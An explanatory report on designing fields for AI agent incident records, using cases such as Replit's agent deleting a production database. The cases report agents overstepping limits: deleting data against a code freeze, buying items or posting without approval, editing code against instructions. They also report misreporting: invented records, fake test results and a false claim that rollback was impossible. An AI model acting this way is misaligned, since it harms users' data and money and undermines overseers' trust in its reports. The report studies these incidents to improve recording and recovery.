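# Recording what AI agents did in incidents: actions, permissions, reversibility and recovery

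## What do AI incident databases record about an agent, and what do they leave out?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by taking steps in other software, not only by producing text. When someone asks it to fix a bug or tidy a folder, it opens files, runs commands and fills in forms until the job is done or something stops it. The model acts on other software only through a program called the harness (researchers also call it scaffolding). The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to use one of those tools, for example to run a certain command in a certain folder. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step.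 A single task can take dozens of tool calls.

An agent's mistakes can change things outside the conversation because its tool calls do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the computer became unusable. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page includes an unauthorised $31.43 purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent and the alleged deletion of a folder holding 15 years of family photographs.

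### Incidents, hazards and coding

An incident database collects events like these, mostly from news reports, so that people can look for patterns across them, as aviation authorities do with accidents and near misses. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, where human editors review entries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to gather entries from the press. The OECD has also published a common reporting framework, a list of questions that governments can adopt for their own incident forms.

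*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definitions of AI incidents and hazards. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

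Both definitions are based on harm, regardless of whether the agent had permission to act. If an agent wipes a test database against instructions and the user restores it from a backup five minutes later, the event is a hazard at most, and probably nobody reports it. Collections built on these definitions will therefore tend to underrepresent mishaps that ended well, which makes it harder to learn how people recover.

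To make incidents countable, a person or model, called the coder, assigns each one values from a fixed list, following written rules called a codebook. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wrote a codebook for the AI Incident Database that includes a field for autonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, level 1 means that the system operated with no human overseeing it at the time; level 2 means that it acted on its own while a person watched and could override it; and level 3 means that it made suggestions and a person chose whether to follow them. Two annotators classified each incident independently before peer review.

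That amount of detail is necessary. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* advises users of its general framework to specify the components in enough detail to extract the information they need, as far as their data allow. A form with a box marked "permissions" would not meet that standard, because two coders could write different things in it and both be right.

### The fields in use now

Every record in the AI Incident Database has a title, a date, a prose description and a set of named entities in fixed roles (developer, deployer, harmed party and implicated system). Outside groups contribute further coding schemes, which the database calls taxonomies. The database's *List of taxonomies* held three in September 2026. The CSET taxonomy covers harm, and its headline fields record the sector and the basis on which harm fell unequally on people. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers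 causes, with fields for the system's known goal, technology and technical failure. The MIT AI Risk Repository taxonomy covers the domain of risk, whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

None of the fields on that list concerns an agent's actions, its permissions or the recovery. CSET's autonomy level comes closest, but CSET may have stopped coding incidents before most agent incidents happened. According to an unofficial copy of the project notes for its taxonomy, the coding ran from June 2022 to June 2024, covered nearly 300 incidents and has since been discontinued.

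The database's editors can label a record with the entity "AI agent systems", usually as an implicated system. By November 2026, the label covered very different incidents, including accidental deletions, the $31.43 purchase, and an espionage campaign in which a purportedly state-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. The label makes agent incidents easier to find, but it does not distinguish an agent that served an attacker from one that acted against its own user's wishes.

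A language model, rather than a person, writes the entries in the OECD's monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, as it stood in early December 2026, describes a daily pipeline. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. When an event enters the monitor, another model writes its title, summary and structured fields from three articles, which the pipeline picks by the ranking of their outlets. The pipeline adds later articles to the entry for about four days. Recovery can easily take longer than that, or get less press coverage than the incident did.

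An open submission process that would let people involved in an incident report it themselves was still under development, and would follow the common reporting framework. That framework has 29 criteria. To choose them, Perset and colleagues gathered 88 criteria from four existing schemes and kept those that appeared in at least three, along with others that filled gaps. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

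Three optional criteria come close to covering agents. The first is the system's task, such as "content generation" or "goal-driven organisation". The second is its maximum autonomy level, from human support to "human-out-of-the-loop". Autonomy doesn't reliably indicate what an agent has permission to do, because an agent that asks before every step may hold a password that can destroy a company, while an agent that nobody watches may only be able to read files. The third, "action(s) taken", records what people did in response rather than what the agent did, under the headings of prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation. A submitter could tick "remediation" without stating whether the lost data was recovered.

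| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | OECD common framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Prose description | Prose summary; general task of the system | Open-text description; general task of the system |
| What it could and might do | Autonomy level, in CSET's coding | None listed | Maximum autonomy level |
| Whether the effect could be undone | None listed | None listed | None |
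| How it was undone | None listed | None listed | People's response, with "remediation" as one choice |

### One entry and its fields

The entry titled OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* shows the consequences. Its summary contains most of what a reader would want first: which agent, what it deleted, how fast, and that a 30-hour outage followed. All of this is in AI-generated prose. The structured fields are as follows:

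- AI principles: safety; robustness and digital security
- Industries: real estate; IT infrastructure and hosting
- Affected stakeholders: business; consumers
- Harm types: economic/property; reputational
- Business function: ICT management and information security
- AI system task: content generation; goal-driven organisation

That list includes neither a deletion nor a database. "Real estate" looks like a plain mistake, since PocketOS serves car-rental firms according to the AI Incident Database. The model presumably misinterpreted "rental management platform" as referring to housing.

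The structured fields offer no way to filter for lost backups, so a hosting company that wanted to count the deletions in which an agent destroyed the backups along with the data might have to read the summaries one by one. PocketOS is one such case. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes another, in which Claude Code ran destructive commands in Terraform, a program for setting up and tearing down cloud infrastructure.

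Even the number of recorded deletions depends on the database. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines several developers' losses in a single entry, while the AI Incident Database lists a founder's wiped home directory and an engineer's deleted database as separate incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI incident databases in general differ so much in structure and detail that they are hard to combine.

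AI incident databases record recovery least well. The OECD's summary of the PocketOS incident mentions "significant data loss" but not recovery, while the AI Incident Database adds that Railway, the hosting provider, helped recover data. The two databases also differ on an earlier deletion by an agent of the coding platform Replit. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed recovery. These are very different outcomes for the database's owner, but neither incident database has a listed field that would have required a coder to choose between them.

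Ezell and colleagues note that the public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue that existing reporting does not adequately capture agents. They propose recording which tools an agent had and which it used, as well as how much autonomy its design allowed and how much it exercised. Their list is meant for incidents in which somebody attacks an agent, though they note that the description of the agent could be reused when the agent itself does the damage. The list does not include whether an effect could be undone or whether anyone undid it.

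### Four questions, four fields

First, the databases leave out what the agent did. A useful record would name the command the agent ran and the change it made in the world. If coded records showed that a few commands caused most of the damage, harness makers could require human approval for only those commands, since users who must approve everything soon stop reading what they approve.

Permission, meaning what the software and credentials technically let an agent do, is different from authorisation, meaning what a person entitled to decide has told the agent it may do. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes the PocketOS case, in which an agent working on staging, a separate copy of the system used for testing, used a broadly scoped access token to delete the production database, the live one that customers depend on. A token that works only on staging would address that mismatch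 between permission and authorisation. It would not help if a user had knowingly given the agent access to production and then worded the request badly.

An action is reversible if its effect could be undone or offset with the means available at the time. Knowing this helps in deciding where to keep backups. If agents repeatedly use one credential to destroy both data and its backups, a backup behind a different credential is worth keeping, because another behind the same one would add little protection.

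Recovery covers what people actually restored or offset, who did it, how and by when. The Replit record suggests giving users a rollback control they can operate without consulting the agent, because the agent was wrong about rollback. One case is weak evidence for a design rule, but with a coded field, researchers could check whether false claims of this kind often delay recovery or did so only once.

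All four answers need separate fields because they vary independently, though a single severity score or a label such as "unauthorised deletion" would be simpler. A user can authorise a deletion, regret it and be unable to undo it, while an agent can break an explicit instruction with an effect that takes a minute to reverse. A refund can offset a purchase, but the purchase still happened. Separate fields also let a coder enter "unknown" for the credentials, which news stories tend to omit, and still record the rest.

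Every added field gives a busy submitter another reason to give up, and Perset and colleagues wanted a concise form. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory. They prefer categories to narrative text for privacy reasons, but warn that very fine categories can identify the company behind a rare combination. The burden on submitters and the risk of identification are both reasons to keep lists of values short.

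Language models can now read the prose and code it on demand, but they don't make fields unnecessary, because they can extract only what the prose includes. The OECD's PocketOS summary, for example, mentions neither the access token nor Railway's help. The original articles may include such details. A field with "unknown" among its values would at least distinguish incidents in which nobody recovered the data from those in which nobody reported whether they had.

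## What happened when Replit's agent deleted a production database?

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community and events business for software founders. In July 2025 he tried to build an app on Replit, a browser-based platform where users describe the software they want in ordinary language and an agent writes it. This practice is known as vibe coding. Lemkin does not code. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, and he hoped to have a working version within 30 days. He posted about the project on X almost daily, so the public record is unusually detailed, but most of it consists of his own posts and his screenshots of the agent's messages.

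### Nine days in July

Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, dates the start of the project to 10 July. By 13 July, the agent was adding invented people to the database and overwriting data without asking. According to Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, it also produced fake reports and a fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. On 16 July, it wrote to Lemkin that it had filled in test results with made-up data, and described itself as "lazy and deceptive". TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Lemkin's complaint of 17 July that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and had lied about a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code.

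Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. Software teams usually enforce a freeze by locking the code, but Lemkin's was an instruction in a chat window, and the agent had already ignored earlier instructions.

Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his post, which said the previous day's work had ended well, "And then -- it deleted our production database." The exact time of the deletion is unclear because Lemkin found the database empty when he returned to it. Gil puts the deletion on day 8, while Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says Lemkin discovered it on day 9, and both may be right.

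The agent's first message, quoted in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, described the database as apparently empty and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. When Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission, it answered yes. It said that it had seen empty database queries, "panicked instead of thinking" and run `npm run db:push` without asking. It said the deleted records covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, because the command had replaced the existing tables with empty ones.

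Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He was probably without his data for a day at most, because LatestLY dates his post about the rollback to 18 July, the same date as the posts about the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) gives 19 July, but it also dates the unit-test complaint a day later than TechTarget does, which a time zone difference would explain.

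He resumed work on the app on 19 July. The next day, he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such a platform. By his account, the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

### The invented data came before the deletion

The dated posts do not support SFist's report that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. The invented people had appeared by 13 July and the false test results by 16 July, and the complaint about the unit test came the day before Lemkin announced the deletion. The agent did make two misleading statements after the deletion. It suggested that something else had cleared the data, and it claimed that rollback was impossible. Lemkin's charge that the agent "hid and lied about it" fits those two statements.

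In a video he recorded after the deletion, Lemkin said that the agent had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people. The Register describes the video but does not say when the agent created those records.

The order affects how a coder would divide up the case. The agent made the fake data days before the deletion, apparently to get past bugs, so this is a separate action with its own effect, and restoring the deleted records would not remove the fake ones. If the agent had made the data to hide the deletion, it would be part of the same incident, as concealment. The fake data also casts some doubt on the number of records lost, because the agent called all 1,206 executives "real" but had been adding people who did not exist to the same app's database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* repeats the agent's figures without explaining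 whether anyone checked them.

### Coding the action and the permission

The agent's own account is not the only evidence of the deletion. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on 20 July that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. Fortune quotes Lemkin as saying later that he should have challenged the agent when it told him it had deleted the database, and would have found that "it was wrong". He probably meant that the agent was wrong about the data being permanently lost, rather than about the deletion itself.

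How the deletion happened is much less certain. The agent's message gives the command, but `npm run` starts whatever script a project has stored under the given name, so the name does not show what happened to the tables. The agent's explanation also leaves a gap, because if the queries came back empty before the command ran, either the queries were faulty or the data had already gone. A database log could show which, but the press reports do not quote one. Masad promised a postmortem to establish exactly what happened. Replit's post of 29 July, as summarised in Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), mentions the deletion but mainly describes new safety features.

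The Stack calls "production" a rather grand term for a quickly built pet project. SaaStr explains that Replit apps then used one database for both testing and live data, and that Lemkin's team had not realised this. Anyone classifying the incident as either "production" or "staging" should choose "production", because the database held the live records, and add a note that the agent had no separate database to work in.

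Because the database was shared, the agent's permissions let it change live data during development work, as both SaaStr and Masad confirm. No one has suggested that it had to get around a technical barrier.

The evidence on whether the agent had authorisation comes mostly from Lemkin, and The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The best evidence is an instruction that the agent quoted back to him: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent also admitted that it had acted during a "code and action freeze", but this is weaker evidence because, according to Tom's Hardware, that phrase was already in Lemkin's question. Lemkin also said that he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". It is hard to tell how many of these warnings concerned the database, because SaaStr connects them with the code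 freeze, whereas The Register quotes the remark just after mentioning the fictional people.

"Forbidden" is still the most reasonable value, because an instruction to make no changes covers deleting a database. Masad did not dispute that Lemkin had given such an instruction. He replied that Replit had heard "the 'code freeze' pain loud and clear".

### Coding the reversal and the recovery

The agent's claim about rollback was false, and the feature's design shows this independently of Lemkin's test. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, described the feature two months before the deletion. Each time Replit saved a checkpoint of an app, it recorded the state of the database along with the code. Neon kept the history of changes to the data, typically for up to seven days. To roll back, Replit asked Neon for a branch, a version of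 the database as it stood at the checkpoint, and replaced the current database with it. Dropping the tables would have emptied the current version but not the history.

If Lemkin had believed the agent and waited until the seven-day window passed, the history he needed might have expired, making the agent's claim true. Masad said the agent made the false claim because it lacked access to the right internal documents. That would explain the claim without any intent to deceive, though an agent without the documents could also have said that it did not know.

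PC Gamer describes one-click restore as a feature Replit added after the incident. A coder relying on that article would conclude that Lemkin could not undo the deletion at the time, and would code it as irreversible. Soto's earlier description shows that both would be wrong.

The accounts also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it "manually", and Gil writes that Lemkin retrieved it himself. A Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, quotes a Fast Company report that Replit recovered it. SFist also reports that Replit confirmed the data was restored from backup. These versions are compatible if Lemkin used a rollback control that Replit had built, which his own post suggests. A codebook would need a rule for such cases. For example, the coder could name the person who started the recovery and list the tool separately.

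It is harder to establish how complete the recovery was, because neither Fortune nor The Register gives the checkpoint Lemkin used or a count of the records that came back. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including edits to the app. Lemkin had rewritten core pages the day before he announced the deletion, and he may have had to redo some of that work.

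### Two coders, two records

Suppose one coder had used only Lemkin's first posts about the deletion, which included screenshots of the agent's replies, and another had waited for his later posts and Replit's response.

| Field | First posts only | Later posts and statements | Main basis for the later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Deletion in production | Deletion in a database shared by testing and live use | Masad's statement; SaaStr's account |
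| Permission | Unknown | Agent could change live data | Masad's statement; SaaStr's account |
| Authorisation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Lemkin's account; an instruction the agent quoted |
| Reversibility | Irreversible | Restorable by rollback | Lemkin's post; Soto's description |
| Recovery | None | Data restored, probably within a day; completeness unknown | Lemkin's post; Replit's confirmation, as SFist reports it |

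Both coders would have followed their sources correctly, but the first would have made one avoidable mistake by recording the agent's opinion about rollback as a fact about the database. "Unknown" would have been the better value until somebody tried the rollback or read the documentation.

Some later reports were less accurate than earlier ones, so waiting would not have been enough by itself. The Register wrote its article before seeing any response from Replit and reported that the rollback had worked. PC Gamer quoted Masad's response, so its article presumably came later, yet it repeated the agent's claim that the deletion was irreversible and left out the recovery. A coder who treated the newest article as the most reliable would have replaced a correct value with a wrong one. Reading Lemkin's thread to the end would have been safer.

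The incident databases do not yet fully reflect the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page links the incident to five reports, and its summary mentions "significant data loss" alongside the delayed recovery. That describes the situation before the rollback fairly well but is misleading as a final outcome, and the OECD monitor's "permanent" loss is more misleading. The AI Incident Database page also lists end users of the SaaStr database among those harmed. PC Gamer quotes the agent as telling Lemkin that users could not reach the platform, but in the same messages the agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", when the project was about eight days old. It would be better to confirm that the app had users before counting them as harmed.

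### What Replit changed

In a post on 20 July, Masad promised separate development and production databases, a staging environment, a requirement that the agent search Replit's documentation, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. He also offered Lemkin a refund for the trouble.

Replit released most of this quickly. According to Plushcap's summaries, separate databases launched in beta on 21 July, for new apps first, with existing apps to follow automatically. Replit (2025) announced on 1 August that the agent could now consult its documentation. The planning mode came out in early September, according to Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025).

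Separating the databases is the most important change, because it removes the agent's permission to do the damage, whether or not the agent follows instructions. Access to the documentation should make false claims about rollback less likely, though the user still has to trust the agent's reading of it. The planning mode only partly addresses the code freeze. It lets a user talk to the agent safely, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze, since the user has to leave the mode to get any work done.

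The separation is also incomplete. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database, but when the user publishes the app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, including deleted tables and columns. An agent could delete a table in development, and a user who published without noticing would delete it from the live data too. The user could then, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, restore the production database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on the Core plan, which Lemkin was paying for when he began.

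## How can a record describe what the agent did?

A coder who records the Replit incident as "deletion in production" combines the operation and the environment in one value and omits what the agent deleted and how much. Separate fields are easier to check and correct. When SaaStr explained that the database was shared, a coder using separate fields would have needed to change only the environment.

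### The parts of an action

Five fields cover most of what an agent can do:

- Operation: read, create, overwrite, delete, send, pay or change access
- Object: the thing the operation affected, such as a file, a customer record or a forum post
- Environment: where the object was, such as a staging system, a production system or the user's laptop
- Amount affected: a number with its unit
- Status: completed, failed, stopped, or reported but not performed

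Some of the operations overlap, so the codebook needs rules for telling them apart. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) counted emptying a file as a write rather than a deletion. The difference may not matter to the file's owner, but a coder has to record one or the other. One workable rule is to record an overwrite if something still exists under the object's name, and a deletion if nothing does.

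Zhong and colleagues also treat leaking a secret as one operation, although the agent first reads the secret and then sends it somewhere. It is better to record these steps separately, because an agent can read a password file without sending the password anywhere.

The environment field needs two sets of values, because "production" and "staging" make sense for a company's servers but not for a laptop. For files on a user's own machine, Zhong and colleagues recorded whether the harm stayed inside the project folder or reached system files, the user's other files or secrets.

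The amount is easy to get wrong without a unit. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) presents a taxonomy based partly on problems that users of coding tools reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. In one report, an agent spent an eight-hour session deleting 3,421 lines of working code and adding 555 lines that did not work. The user wrote that this had compromised 23 days of development. The paper describes the loss as 23 days of work in one place and as more than eight hours of human effort in another, where Al Hasan and Biswas seem to have mistaken the length of the session for the size of the loss. The number of lines is the best value for the amount field because anyone with the project's history can count them.

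In the status field, "failed" means that the action ended in an error, and "stopped" means that a person or a safeguard prevented it. In another issue from the same study, an agent relying on documentation that was eight days out of date planned to replace the login system of a working production app. According to the issue, it admitted, "I would have broken a working production system". Al Hasan and Biswas use this case to illustrate features that users lost, but the quote describes a loss that did not happen. A coder who entered "stopped" would have kept the case out of the count of lost features.

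### One tool call, one session or one incident?

These fields could describe a single tool call, a session or a whole incident, and the choice affects every count researchers later make.

A tool call is the smallest unit of action to record, and a harness can log each one automatically. But deleting a hundred files may take a hundred calls if the agent deletes them one at a time, or one call if it deletes the folder that contains them. When an agent works through a browser, a tool call may be a click at some point on the screen, and a click that places an order looks much like one that closes an advert.

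A session is usually too large a unit for describing what an agent did. Zhong and colleagues describe a session as starting when a user launches the agent in a project folder and gives it a task, and ending when the agent finishes or the user quits. A session can include hundreds of tool calls, most of them harmless. Sessions also don't match incidents, since Lemkin's trouble with Replit's agent lasted more than a week.

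Researchers have mostly coded whole reports, such as a GitHub issue or a blog post, and found that one label per report was not enough. Al Hasan and Biswas allowed several labels per issue because many issues described more than one kind of failure. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about agents that did not act as their users expected, instead used a language model to extract each passage that described a failure and label it separately. The study identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and about a third of the posts described more than one category of failure.

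Attaching several labels to one incident can make it unclear which labels belong together. If a record lists "delete" and "create", "staging" and "production", and "completed" and "stopped", readers can't tell whether the agent completed the deletion in production or someone stopped it.

It would be clearer to keep one record per incident, with one row per action. An action would be a series of tool calls that apply the same operation to the same object in the same environment. The coder would start a new row whenever the operation, object, environment or status changes. Deleting a hundred files from one folder would take one row, with "100 files" as the amount. Zhong and colleagues mention an agent that corrupted a settings file during an installation and then deleted it, which would take two rows. The Replit incident would also take two, one for the invented people and one for the deleted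 records.

Filling in a row for each action takes time, so coders should be allowed to skip most of what the agent did. They could record only the actions that had an unwanted effect and those a reader needs to know about to understand that effect. Researchers should also say whether they are counting incidents or rows, because a thoroughly documented incident will have more rows than a similar one described in two sentences.

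### Command, intention and effect

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, he asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new sub-folder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating a new folder and moving the files there.

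According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and issued a move command for each file. It then listed the contents of the old folder, found nothing there, and declared this stage of the job complete. Listing the new folder's contents would have revealed the problem.

The accounts agree that Gupta lost his files but differ on how. Vanlightly writes that the move commands deleted the files one by one. The AI Incident Database titles its entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, but describes the moves as overwriting all but one file. According to a copy on frontpage of a Hacker News discussion, the agent told Gupta that it had sent the files "to an unknown location".

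Overwriting is the most plausible explanation. When a move command names a destination folder that does not exist, the computer commonly treats the name as a new name for the file. Each file moved this way replaces the one before it, until only the last remains. This would explain why one file survived. It may also explain why the agent could not find that file, since the agent said it could not search outside the project folder.

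| Command | Intended result | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a folder | A new, empty folder | None | Failed |
| Move each file into the folder | The same files in a new place | Loss of all but one file, probably by overwriting | Completed |
| List the old folder | Confirmation that the files had moved | None | Completed |

In the Gemini CLI incident, the data loss came from commands that ran, while the only command that failed did no damage by itself. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) attributes the loss to the agent's "hallucination and failure to execute commands properly", which doesn't distinguish the failed command from those that ran.

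The operation field should record the effect of the agent's action, so the entry in the second row of the table would be "overwrite". A coder who went by the command would enter "move", and one who went by the intention would enter something like "reorganise". A researcher looking for data loss would not find this case under either value.

Zhong and colleagues give a more general reason for distrusting commands. A harness that blocks `rm`, the standard delete command, to prevent deletion will miss `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete files. The same command can also have different effects in different projects. For example, a routine build command might run a script, hidden in a malicious component, that reads the user's login key for other machines.

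The command is still worth recording in a field of its own, because harnesses can only ask for approval of a command before it runs, when the effect does not exist yet. The intended result is worth recording too, because comparing it with the request and the effect helps to identify the kind of mistake. Zhong and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Wrong goal: an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive.
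- Wrong scope: an agent that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code.
- Incorrect tool use: an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because the command line reads that character as the home folder.

A user who read the agent's plan in advance might catch the first two mistakes but would probably miss the third, because the plan would look fine. Gemini CLI's mistake was closest to the third kind.

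To record "intention", the coder needs only the user's request and whatever plan the agent wrote before it acted, and doesn't have to make a claim about what goes on inside the model. Al Hasan and Biswas similarly annotated each incident with the expected and actual behaviour, and they explain that their category names, such as "deception", describe patterns in an agent's output rather than its intent.

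The agent's own explanation afterwards is less useful. Gemini CLI told Gupta that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", which was a guess. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter argued that an agent asked to explain itself only role-plays an answer. Another replied that the agent can at least reread the session, including parts that some tools don't show the user. Both may be right, so a coder could use the explanation to decide what to check but shouldn't copy it into the record.

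### Spending

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to another delivery service, Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm.

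The eggs cost $13.19. Operator had also agreed to a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, which brought the total to $31.43. It told Fowler that the total was $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees.

A coder could therefore find three amounts in the same article. The right one to record is the amount charged, preferably from a card statement or receipt, because the agent's own figure was more than a third too low. An itemised amount would be better, since more than half the money went on things other than eggs.

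The record also needs a field for the payee. The AI Incident Database's entry *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* has no such field. It lists Instacart with OpenAI among the alleged developers and deployers of the AI system, although in Fowler's account Instacart was the shop. A researcher could not use the entity fields to find out which shops' checkouts agents had used without permission.

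Spending is harder to record when the agent sets up something that keeps charging. In one GitHub issue from Al Hasan and Biswas's study, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent did not check the dataset's size, the available price tiers or what the developer already had. It created a business-grade database at $375 a month, along with app services and storage accounts that duplicated existing ones, and gave no warning about the cost. Six months later, the developer received a bill for $2,400 for a setup that should have cost roughly $30.

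The operation here is "create", because the agent made things that Microsoft then charged the developer for, rather than paying anyone itself. If coders used "pay" for both cases, the record would not distinguish a purchase, which a card alert can reveal within minutes, from a standing charge, which can go unnoticed for months.

A record of standing charges needs five extra values: the rate, the total so far, the date the charges started, the date someone noticed them, and the expected cost. With only one field for the amount, one coder might enter $375 (the monthly rate), another $2,400 (the total) and a third $2,370 (the total minus the expected cost). The rate also helps coders check the total. Six months of the database would cost $2,250, so the duplicated services presumably account for most of the remaining $150.

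The dates matter because Al Hasan and Biswas give this case the highest score on their severity scale, which they reserve for "immediate, irreversible harm". The cost was not immediate, and the developer could have avoided most of it by noticing the database in the first month. The reversibility field should cover whether Microsoft or Instacart would have refunded the money.

### Messages

Oso, which sells access-control software, maintains a list of agent incidents called *AI Agents Gone Rogue*. It includes a case at Meta in which a software engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a question posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's explicit approval. A second employee acted on the advice, which set off a chain of events that exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted nearly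 two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

The agent's action looks trivial in the common fields, which show only that it sent one post to an internal forum. The harm depended on what a reader did next, so a message also needs fields for its recipients and for whether anyone read it or acted on it. The recipients of a forum post are everyone who can open the forum, but in this case the size of that audience matters less than the fact that one person followed the advice.

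In Oso's account, access changed only after the second employee acted, so a coder should enter "change access" in its own row with a person as the actor, not as the agent's operation. Oso does not quote the agent's advice or explain what the employee did with it, so the record should mark as "unknown" whether the advice was wrong or the employee misapplied sound advice. A second source would help, because Oso has an obvious interest in incidents that better access control might have prevented.

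The number of messages an agent sends is a poor measure of harm, as another case on the same list shows. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to his iMessage account so that it could send a daily news digest. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and also messaged random contacts. That is over 500 times as many messages as in the Meta case, but the consequences were much less serious, as far as Oso reports.

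A record should give the number of messages and the number of recipients separately, since sending many messages to a spouse is different from sending one message to each of 500 clients. It would also help to record the type of recipient, such as the user, a colleague, an outside contact or the public. This would avoid naming people who never chose to be part of an incident.

"Read" will often be unknown, because many systems don't report it and few journalists ask. "Acted on" is easier to fill in when something went wrong, because a person who followed the advice must have seen it. Both fields should default to "unknown", since people may have reacted without anyone reporting it.

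### Code

In September 2025, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch an app running on Cloudflare Workers, a service for hosting code. The developer told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code," according to a GitHub issue that Al Hasan and Biswas quote. The agent edited `wrangler.toml`, an existing configuration file, and the system then failed to start.

The agent also added code that relied on a library for Amazon's storage service, without checking that the library worked on Cloudflare. The code crashed the production system, and the developer needed an emergency rollback to restore it.

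These are two actions, and "edited code against instructions" accurately describes only the first. The second was arguably the kind of addition the developer had asked for, but it took down the live system. A single-row record would probably omit the crash or attribute it to the wrong change.

Code changes need extra fields because an edit can exist for a long time without affecting anyone. Developers usually work on a branch, a separate line of changes. When the work is ready, someone merges it into the main version, often after a review, and then deploys that version to make it live. For each change, the record should give the branch, the furthest stage the change reached (edited, pushed to the shared project, merged or deployed) and who moved it there.

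According to the quoted parts of the issue, the agent pushed code without the developer checking it. The crash shows that the new library reached production, but the quoted parts do not identify the branch or who deployed the code. Deployment may have been automatic, since some projects deploy whenever someone pushes a change. It is also unclear whether the edit to `wrangler.toml` stopped the app on the developer's machine or in production, which the deployment field would have prompted someone to ask.

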